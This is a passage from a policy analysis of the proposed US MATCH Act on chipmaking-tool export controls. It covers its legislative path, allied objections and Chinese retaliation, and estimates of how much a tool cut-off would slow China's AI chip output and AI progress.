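Few export-control bills pass on their own, so the sponsors looked for a larger bill to attach MATCH to. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and in June Baumgartner proposed adding MATCH to the House's version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment was close to the April substitute but required officials to consult allies when drawing up the list of tools. It also allowed officials to keep their certifications confidential, which could spare an allied government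 public judgment of its controls.

The Senate's package of amendments to its defence bill would include MATCH and two measures on AI chips, according to a news report that Senator Banks' office carried on 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). American Compass described the Senate's version of MATCH as stronger than the one the House committee had passed. Beijing promptly denounced the plan, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

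The defence bill then met opposition for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in mid-July in protest against the war in Iran. The House passed its own on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

Leaders of the two chambers spent the autumn negotiating a joint text. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval MATCH needed, Faisal reports. Its inclusion still looked uncertain on the morning of 8 December, when IO+ published *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) in the Netherlands, but the joint text released later that day included MATCH.

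Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the original version. The softened version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today, Shepardson and Freifeld report. McGuire's description doesn't identify the changes, but they are most likely the ones the House had already made by June: more time for the allies, a presumption of refusal instead of a flat ban, looser rules on servicing and fewer named companies. The word "several" also suggests a shorter list of tools than the one in the April bills.

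The exception for existing foreign-owned factories survived. 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report of 9 December, describes the exception as important for Samsung and SK Hynix, which make a large part of their memory chips in China.

The bill still needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature. If it became law around 20 December with the House's 240-day schedule, the allies would have until mid-August 2027, or until mid-October with the full extension to 300 days. China could buy about 74 more immersion machines in those 300 days at its 2024 rate.

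### What Washington could withhold

Supporters of the MATCH Act assume that the United States can make foreign toolmakers comply. There is good evidence that it can when the target is a company. TSMC gave up a customer worth about a seventh of its revenue, and ASML complied with the US licence requirement for the NXT:1980i in 2023.

ASML has strong reasons to obey. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, so selling one $70 million scanner without a license could bring a $140 million fine. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and the government can bar an offender from receiving American goods. The House substitute requires the Commerce Department to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers explaining the new rules and the penalties, so they could not plead ignorance.

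The larger threat is to ASML's supply of American light sources and other parts, without which it can't finish any machine. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's expected sales this year, and the company would give up those sales if keeping them meant losing nearly all the rest.

#### The effect on American chipmakers

But stopping the parts would do serious damage in the United States. ASML shipped about 15 EUV and immersion machines a month in 2025, so a three-month embargo might delay about 45 machines once ASML's stocks of parts ran out. Intel, Micron, TSMC and Samsung would all have to wait for machines, including those meant for TSMC's factories in Arizona and Samsung's in Texas. The delay would also make it harder for TSMC to produce more of Nvidia's chips.

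An embargo would hurt China less at first, because it already owns hundreds of immersion machines. ASML's managers know all this, so they would have reason to doubt a threat to cut the company off completely.

Washington could instead let ASML keep receiving parts on condition that it uses none of them in machines for China, and prosecute the company if it breaks that condition. TSMC and Intel would lose nothing as long as ASML complied. The bills list this method among others, and it is a far more credible threat than an embargo.

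#### Tokyo Electron

The United States has less power over Tokyo Electron's supply of parts. The House substitute mentions radio-frequency power generators and electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place, as possible chokepoints, but Japanese companies make both. Tokyo Electron could probably remove many American components from its machines over a few years, and a threshold of zero would give it a reason to try. It would find it much harder to get chips for its machines that were made without American tools.

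Washington could also close the American market to the company, as Congress did to Toshiba Machine in 1988. American factories could buy milling machines from other suppliers, but Intel and Micron couldn't equip a new production line without coating and developing machines, which come almost entirely from Tokyo Electron and its Japanese rival Screen.

A ban on Tokyo Electron's etching and deposition machines would be easier for American chipmakers to bear, because Applied Materials and Lam Research sell alternatives. But it would also give those two companies their rival's American customers, and the Japanese government would have good grounds to call it protectionism.

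#### Where compulsion is weakest

American law can't force a foreign government to help. If the Dutch government refused to cooperate, the United States couldn't rely on Dutch customs to check exports and would depend on ASML's own records. Those might be enough for new scanners, which are few and very hard to hide. The European Union could also forbid its companies to obey the American rules, as it did with US sanctions on Iran in 2018. Most large European companies left Iran anyway, because they valued the American market more than the Iranian one.

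Servicing would be much harder to control. ASML employs many Chinese engineers in China, and a factory can train its own staff or hire ASML's. The House substitute would use two existing American rules, one against helping anyone break the export regulations and one against working on goods that were part of a violation. If a Chinese factory obtained a part illegally, a Dutch engineer who knowingly repaired the machine containing it could be breaking American law. That might lead ASML to withdraw its engineers, but it would have little effect on a Chinese technician with no plans to visit the United States. The technician would still need spare parts and software that only ASML can supply.

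## Why allied governments resist a full cut-off

The United States can probably make ASML and Tokyo Electron follow American rules. But a cut-off would work much better with the support of allied governments, whose countries would lose sales and face China's reaction. Those governments' interests differ considerably. The Dutch government has openly fought the MATCH Act since June 2026, while Taiwan has little commercial reason to oppose it.

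### The Netherlands

ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company. In 2025, China provided 27% of its revenue from machines and servicing, and the United States about 16%, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The often-cited figure of $1 to 1.5 billion covers only servicing.

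The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that he shared the American concern about sensitive technology reaching military users but warned against "cooperation by force". On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI and chip supply chains. The Dutch government therefore accepts much of the American aim but wants to decide for itself which machines ASML can sell.

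### Japan

Tokyo Electron depends on China more than ASML does, getting 44% of its revenue there in 2024 compared with ASML's 36%. But a joint ban would restrict Applied Materials and Lam Research equally, so they couldn't take over Tokyo Electron's Chinese orders.

Nikon would lose little at first because it sells so few immersion machines. But it plans a new model for its 2028 fiscal year, and Chinese factories cut off from ASML would be unusually eager to try it. The ban would close that market just before the new model went on sale.

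Japan belongs to Pax Silica, and its most public dispute in 2026 has been with Beijing. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan, and China has been putting pressure on Japanese companies ever since. The dispute could make Tokyo more willing to join a full cut-off, because it has less goodwill in Beijing left to protect, or less willing, because it has just seen how Beijing can retaliate.

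### Germany

Germany's direct stake is in the parts its companies supply for ASML's machines. ASML sold about €8.1 billion of machines to China in 2025. Production costs are roughly half of its revenue, and it buys about 80% of its components and materials from other companies. Its suppliers worldwide could therefore have earned at most about €3 billion from those machines. Zeiss, which makes the optics, probably got the largest share.

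Trumpf would lose less, because its lasers go into EUV machines, which China already can't buy. But it also makes power supplies for etching and deposition tools, so the bill's ban on components for Chinese toolmakers could hurt it.

The bigger German worry is probably the car industry. Volkswagen delivers about three in ten of its cars in China, and the whole industry relies on Chinese magnets and simple chips. German ministers therefore have to consider possible Chinese retaliation against Volkswagen as well as possible US measures against Zeiss.

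### South Korea and Taiwan

By common estimates, Samsung makes roughly 40% of its storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its ordinary memory in Wuxi. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between the country where a firm is headquartered and the country where it produces, and point out that neither link alone gives a government control. For these Korean-owned factories, Seoul can regulate the companies, Beijing can regulate the plants, and Washington can block shipments of chipmaking tools.

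Washington has already used that power. In 2025 it ended the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix equip these factories and replaced it with one-year approvals. Both companies now need the United States to renew their approvals every year, which gives Seoul a strong reason not to fight Congress in public. South Korea has also joined Pax Silica.

With existing foreign-owned factories exempted, the MATCH Act could even help Samsung and SK Hynix. Their Chinese competitors, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's equipment and would struggle to expand without it, according to CSIS. CSIS warns that slower expansion would worsen the memory shortage at a time when prices had risen by about 90% in a single quarter. Higher memory prices hurt phone makers and data centres but benefit the Korean firms.

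South Korea's government mainly fears Chinese retaliation, which the country has faced before. In 2017 the Korean retailer Lotte gave up land for an American missile-defence system. Chinese authorities then closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China, officially over fire safety, and the company sold its stores there.

Taiwan has the least to lose commercially. China provides about a tenth of TSMC's revenue and North America about three quarters. TSMC's factories in Nanjing and Shanghai make older chips and should come under the same exception as the Korean ones. SMIC also competes with TSMC. Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025, and van Gerven reports that Taiwan has expressed support for Pax Silica.

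### Europe's response in November and December 2026

The Dutch campaign became much more public once it was clear that Congress might pass the bill that year. On 18 November, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the foreign ministry calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners".

Eight days later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and would also hurt chip industries elsewhere in Europe. He said that if Congress passed it, the Dutch government would ask the US administration "to not enforce it" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The cabinet was also preparing for the bill to become law (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

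Washington might agree not to enforce its own law. Under the House version, officials would "normally" refuse licences, so a president who wants good relations with the Dutch or Chinese government could allow exceptions.

EU trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, joined them by video, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, and several ministers raised the bill with Greer. Both points come from *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, summarizes POLITICO's reporting.

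The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing" (The Star, *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business*, 2026). The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said France was worried but would wait to see what Congress decided.

Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and had "no leakage". That may be true of the machines the Dutch government has banned, but the American complaint is mostly about lawful sales. ASML sold China about 90 immersion machines in 2024 with Dutch approval.

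In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", as People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) approvingly reports. Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

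#### Possible countermeasures

Brussels is also preparing for a trade confrontation with Washington, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). The EU has two laws that might apply.

The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The statute would cover the MATCH Act only if the European Commission added the act to the annex.

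The EU's 2023 anti-coercion instrument allows it to respond to economic pressure on a member state with tariffs or with limits on services, investment and public contracts. Member states must first find by a qualified majority that coercion is taking place.

The blocking statute would mainly hurt ASML. The company would almost certainly obey the US government anyway to keep its supply of American parts, and the Dutch authorities would then have to decide whether to punish the country's most valuable company.

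The anti-coercion instrument fits the case better, because the EU wrote it for foreign governments that threaten trade to make a member state change its policy, but the votes to use it would be hard to find. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, argues that hesitant governments can stall the process before anyone discusses a response, because even recognising coercion requires a majority. A qualified majority takes 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the EU's population. The Netherlands and the five countries that backed it make six, with about 45%. Even a government that criticises the bill in a meeting may not want a tariff war over it.

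### The objections and the replies to them

#### Sovereignty

The Dutch government holds that each country sets its own export rules. CSIS adds that new controls would require slow legislation in both the Netherlands and Japan. In 2023, both governments used national law to control goods outside the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which contradicts CSIS's claim that neither can do so.

Japan needed about 180 days after the January 2023 understanding to bring its rules into effect, and the Netherlands needed about 220. By that standard, the 150 days in the original bills are too short, but the 240 days in the House's revised text would be just enough for governments that wanted to comply.

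Supporters of the bill reply that the allies would get the first chance to write the rules and have the same interest at stake as the United States. According to IO+, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's scanners to develop domestic toolmakers, which would eventually drive ASML and its peers from the market.

The objection is weak when applied to American control of a light source made in San Diego, but much stronger when a single American-designed component would bring a $70 million Dutch machine under US law. CSIS also doubts that Washington could negotiate properly even if it wanted to, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many experienced staff and cut back contact with foreign governments. The deadline could pass partly because too few American officials were available to negotiate.

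#### Revenue that pays for research

Toolmakers fund new machines from sales of their current ones, so losing Chinese customers could in principle leave them with less money for research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models the same problem for American chipmakers and finds that losing commercial customers in China would reduce their revenue and could in turn reduce their research.

If ASML sells about €8.9 billion of goods and services to China this year and half of that is left after production costs, it will have about €4.5 billion from China to spend on research and everything else. That is nearly as much as its entire 2025 research budget of roughly €4.7 billion.

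But ASML isn't short of money. Its net profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone was €5 billion, Quell reports, more than it spent on research in all of 2025. Demand from AI is also growing faster than ASML can expand, so other customers would probably buy some of the machines that China no longer could. Losing Chinese sales would hurt ASML more in a slump. In 2023, when chipmakers elsewhere postponed their orders, Chinese customers kept its factories busy. The loss would also be more serious for Tokyo Electron, which earns a larger share of its revenue in China.

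#### Unequal burdens

Both sides complain about unfairness. American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies on US lists have fallen, while Tokyo Electron's and ASML's more than tripled in two years. Zeiss says the new measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies.

Zeiss's argument is reasonable for immersion lithography. No American company makes these machines, so a ban on them costs American toolmakers nothing directly. China bought about 90 of them from ASML in 2024, worth about $6.3 billion at $70 million each. Sales by the three big American toolmakers to listed Chinese companies fell by about $1 billion between 2022 and 2024. The full American loss was larger, because the controls also stopped some sales to unlisted companies, but these figures give an idea of the difference in scale.

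Washington could offer allies something in return, and the Senate bill directs officials to consider "positive incentives". So far, allies have mostly faced penalties and threats. CSIS mentions steep American tariffs on European countries and repeated threats to invade a NATO ally, which make it hard for any European politician to defend a concession to Washington.

#### Nvidia's licences

Dutch critics also ask why ASML should give up its customers in China while the US government licenses Nvidia's sales there and takes a quarter of the proceeds.

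The United States replies that an H200 will be out of date in a few years, while an immersion lithography machine can print chips for decades. The distinction is fair, but it is less convincing because the controls are supposed to limit China's computing power, which the H200s it received increased immediately.

American inconsistency matters most because it leaves allies unsure what the United States will do later. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as torn between making deals with China and firmly enforcing controls, and considers a middle course more likely than either. If the Dutch parliament banned sales of immersion lithography tools to China and a later president relaxed American controls in a trade deal, ASML would have lost its Chinese customers for nothing. The MATCH Act would reduce this risk for chipmaking tools by limiting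 what a president can undo, but the defence bill that contains it would still let officials license H200 exports to China.

### What Chinese retaliation has done so far

Since 2023, China has used several kinds of economic pressure, some against the United States and some against its allies. This pressure has shut car factories several times, but it isn't known to have shut an advanced chip factory.

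| Measure | Effect on factories | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 | Exports stopped for about a month and prices rose | Still required |
| Ban on selling both metals to the United States, December 2024 | American buyers turned to stocks and other countries | Suspended in November 2025, originally until 27 November 2026 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, April 2025 | Ford and Suzuki stopped some car production | Not part of the 2025 suspension |
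| Wider rare-earth rules, October 2025 | Little, because China suspended them within weeks | Suspended originally until 10 November 2026 |
| Ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, October 2025 | Honda shut plants in Mexico | China exempted chips for civilian use in November 2025 |
| Export ban on listed Japanese organisations, June 2026 | Japanese business groups report trouble buying rare earths | In force |
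| Regulations on supply chains and foreign jurisdiction, April 2026 | None known | In force |
| Deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane, September 2026 | Higher costs for Chinese buyers | In force provisionally |

#### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium and more than half its germanium. Chipmakers use them in radio, optical and power chips and in small amounts in processors. A factory can store months of supply, which helps explain why China's export controls on them raised prices without stopping production.

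China's restrictions on rare earths have done more damage. Rare earths go into the magnets in electric motors, and carmakers keep small stocks. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences in response to American tariffs. Officials didn't ban exports, but they were so slow to approve them that Ford closed a factory in Chicago for about a week and Suzuki halted production of a small car in Japan.

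China's rules of October 2025, now suspended, would have reached much further. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value. This was China's version of the American de minimis rule. Officials would have judged uses in advanced chipmaking case by case. If the suspension lapses, ASML could need a Chinese licence to ship a machine to TSMC.

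American chipmakers also rely on China, which has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips and supplies more than 5% of their equipment and materials, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

#### Nexperia

The Nexperia dispute probably influenced Dutch thinking the most. Nexperia is a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company. It makes very simple chips, many of which sell for a few cents, and packages most of them in Dongguan, in southern China.

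Wingtech was on the US Entity List. On 29 September 2025 the US extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them, which would have covered Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took powers to block decisions by Nexperia's management, saying it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. CSIS attributes the move partly to American pressure.

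Within days China banned exports from the Dongguan factory. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America ran short of chips, and Honda shut plants in Mexico. In November the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year as part of a truce with China. China let civilian exports resume, and the Dutch government suspended its order. The company's European and Chinese halves remained in dispute, and in February 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into how the company had been run.

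The case shows that Beijing will punish the Netherlands for something connected with an American rule, and that Washington may then drop the rule. Beijing's response to an agreed export control could differ, because the Dutch government had acted alone and under an old emergency law.

#### Pressure on Japan

On 29 June 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, 2026). Chinese companies may not sell the first group any goods with both civilian and military uses, and officials check sales to the second group more closely (China Daily, *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*, 2026). The foreign ministry said at a press conference that ordinary trade would be unaffected, but a reporter there pointed out that Japanese business groups already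 saw an effect on civilian purchases of rare earths. Even the Chinese state outlet Global Times included the reporter's remark in *Law-abiding and trustworthy Japanese entities have no need to worry* (2026).

In September China targeted Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to lay down thin films. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that importers must now deposit up to 99.2% of the price with Chinese customs while an anti-dumping investigation continues. A Chinese factory that orders $100,000 of the gas from a Japanese firm such as Shin-Etsu may have to pay almost $200,000, including the deposit.

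This measure also hurts China's own chipmakers, because Japan leads in the purest grades. Beijing may think Chinese producers can fill the gap, or it may accept the harm. The dispute began over Taiwan, not chipmaking tools, so Japan can't protect itself from such measures just by being lenient on tool exports.

#### The regulations of April 2026

China's new regulations may matter more to ASML than restrictions on any metal. CSIS reports that one set, on supply-chain security, combines China's export controls and anti-sanctions rules in a single framework. Another, which the State Council issued on 7 April, allows China to take countermeasures against foreign laws if it considers their application abroad unlawful. According to IO+, foreign companies face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

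Suppose ASML has a contract to maintain scanners at a factory in Shanghai. If the MATCH Act forbids the work and ASML stops, China could penalise the company or its local staff. If ASML continues, it could lose access to American parts. It could also face legal action in Europe under the blocking statute.

#### How far the fear should count

Allies can reduce China's power to retaliate. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), a think-tank report on the American chip industry, recommends mineral reserves, investment in new capacity, and second suppliers that factories have tested in advance. This approach has partly worked for Japan. After China held back rare earths during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and cut China's share of its supply from around 90% to around 60%.

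That took more than a decade, however, and the MATCH Act would give the allies months. *Chained to China* (2025), by the US congressional commission USCC, also warns that such vulnerabilities can take years to unwind.

A full cut-off could also make retaliation more likely. China has a reason to spare ASML because Chinese factories need its new immersion machines and its servicing of old ones. If the Netherlands stopped both, Beijing would have much less to lose by withholding the magnets that ASML uses. Partial controls and a credible threat of more may therefore protect allies better than a full cut-off.

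### Whether China would be hurt more

China also has to consider its own losses. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. The study, by Daniel Carey, uses input-output tables to trace chips and models a shock to supply from Taiwan and a decoupling.

An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other. It can reveal chips that an industry uses without buying them directly:

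Total chip content = chips bought directly + chips inside purchased parts + chips inside the parts of those parts, and so on

Suppose a carmaker spends $2 on chips and $20 on electronic parts for every $100 of cars it sells. If chips make up 15% of the value of the parts, the cars contain another $3 of chips, for a total of $5. If 40% of these chips come from Taiwan, then $2 of every $100 of cars depends on Taiwan, even if the carmaker has never dealt with a Taiwanese company. Researchers can trace the same chain across borders with international input-output tables. *Hidden Exposure* (2023), a paper for a Brookings conference, used this method to show that American manufacturers rely on China far more than ordinary trade figures suggest, because goods from third countries contain Chinese parts.

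China's higher exposure is plausible because China assembles a large part of the world's phones, computers and appliances, and imports hundreds of billions of dollars of chips a year to do so. But the method measures dependence by value, and a shortage of low-value parts can still stop a factory. Nexperia's chips are a tiny fraction of the price of a car, yet Honda couldn't finish its cars without them. Input-output tables also group cheap and advanced chips together, and simple versions of the method assume that buyers can't switch suppliers.

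For allied governments the larger problem is that the 2.7 compares only China and the United States. A shock that hurts China more than the United States may hurt South Korea or Japan more than either. An estimate of the first-year cost of a war over Taiwan, which Insurance Journal (2026) published in February, shows how different the order can be:

| Economy | Estimated loss of GDP in the first year |
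|---|---|
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| United States | 6.6% |

In a war, the United States would lose less than the other four economies in the table, and two of the allies would lose more than China. These losses are not a forecast for a ban on chipmaking tools, because a war would do far more than interrupt chip supplies.

A comparison of the harm from a chip war could help ministers in The Hague or Seoul only if it included their own countries and covered China's exports as well as its imports. China is weak in advanced chips and the machines that make them, but it supplies magnets, metals and cheap components that European and Japanese carmakers can run out of within weeks. A Dutch minister can therefore accept that a chip war would hurt China 2.7 times as much as it hurt the United States and still expect the first factory closures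 to be in Europe.

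## Whether a full cut-off would hold China back

A cut-off would cost the allies sales and expose them to retaliation, so its value to them depends on how much it would slow China. The argument that it would slow China a great deal has four premises:

1. With fewer AI chips, China will have weaker AI.
2. China's output of AI chips depends on foreign tools and memory.
3. The foreign machines already in China will fail if their makers stop servicing them.
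4. China can't build replacements in time.

Even if the installed machines kept running, a ban on new ones could slow China's growth, but the effect would take years to appear.

### Fewer chips and weaker AI

China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, yet its best models are only some months behind the best public American ones. The gap is probably wider than that, because the leading American developers have stronger models they haven't released. In early December 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

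Better algorithms explain much of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that they cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. If two developers have the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power, a rough estimate of the delay is:

Delay in years = log(how many times less computing power) ÷ log(6)

A developer with a quarter of its rival's computing power would be about nine months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 15 months behind. If Chinese developers trail by less than that, they either concentrate their chips on a few models or get outside help.

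One kind of help is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered this the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Limits on chips and tools do little to stop distillation, but because it requires a stronger model to learn from, it can't by itself put a Chinese developer ahead.

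Some of the best evidence for critics of chip controls comes from Anthropic, an American AI developer that supports the controls. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large clusters. A reply notes that the figure applies to most of the models, not all, so the strongest ones may have used more.

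Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

Rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

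If progress scales with computing power raised to the power of 0.45, which is a rough guess, a developer with equally good researchers but a tenth of the computing power would progress about 35% as fast (0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35). But if AI models do most of the research, the labour also runs on chips, and the developer would progress only about a tenth as fast.

That is already starting to happen. The independent evaluator METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did up to late 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half because Anthropic also increased its research computing power.

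Some algorithms also help more when a developer has more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A Chinese developer with fewer chips than its rivals could copy such a technique from a published paper and still gain less from it than they do.

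A shortage of chips also limits how much AI a country can use and sell, however good its models are. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though low prices and free models probably account for part of the gap.

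The first premise is therefore only partly true of today's models. Having fewer chips has limited China's use of AI more clearly than it has limited the quality of its models, but chips will matter more for quality as AI does more of the research.

### What limits Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. That puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei.

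The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also puts the figure at 4% for 2026 and expects it to fall to 2% in 2027. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, estimates that Chinese designers have about 13% of the world market, but it counts chips rather than computing power and includes Huawei's Chinese rivals.

Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends heavily on where Huawei gets it:

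| Chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make roughly a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output.

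That 1% leaves out chips like the 950PR, which Huawei could also make without foreign memory. In 2026 the chips with Chinese HBM come to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output, and adding the 950PR raises this to about 2%. The 950PR is good at processing a user's request but slower at writing the answer, because its memory is slower.

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei in HBM-based chips into a difference in memory supply and a difference in computing power per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes the gap about 200-fold. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should narrow the difference in memory to 11 times, but the difference in computing power per gigabyte should grow to nine times, mainly because SMIC can't get EUV machines. The overall gap would then be about 100-fold.

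A cut-off could make the most difference to the memory forecast, in which CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, expands its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. CXMT still buys foreign tools, and the MATCH Act would add restrictions on it for the first time (CNAS, 2026).

A cut-off in 2027 couldn't reduce Huawei's 2028 output by much, because that output is likely to be very small. It would have a larger effect later. In an optimistic case for China, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. To make that many, China would have to expand its memory production hugely, and much of that expansion would be difficult without foreign machines.

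#### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of how many of its own chips the company can put at one site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs, since a building can't run more chips than it can cool. They also looked for moving fans and water vapour to tell which buildings were in use. From Huawei's sales, they estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips.

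That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Horinger is less useful as a measure of what Chinese factories can do, because many of its 910Cs probably contain foreign logic dies and memory. A planned building with Ascend 950s will be a better test.

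The site is also large enough to train a good model. At the 910C's 16-bit speed, and assuming the chips do useful work 30% of the time, Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. That is more than Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models. But software could prevent such a training run. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

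### Keeping the installed machines running

Chipmaking machines need continuous servicing. ChinaTalk describes ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers who work full time in customers' factories, doing preventive maintenance, recalibrating machines and replacing worn parts. An immersion machine's laser, for example, eventually wears out. ASML stores parts near its customers and reports meeting more than 99% of requests within 24 hours. A factory that can count on such deliveries has little reason to stockpile parts, although a long warning before a ban would give it time to do so.

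#### How long they might last

Nobody outside the industry has good data on how long the machines would run without ASML. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think all the machines would stop working within a year. McGuire (2025) argues in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Protecting the Foundation*, that China probably couldn't keep its immersion machines running. Elsewhere in the testimony, he argues that China's advanced production would probably "degrade", which is easier to defend.

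ASML's field engineers in China are mostly Chinese, and ChinaTalk expects many of them to stay and keep doing the work for higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, but Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories already buy second-hand wafer stages, optics and sensors and have independent engineers install them.

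A factory can also strip broken machines for parts. Suppose it has 100 machines, and from every four that break down it can repair three with parts from the fourth:

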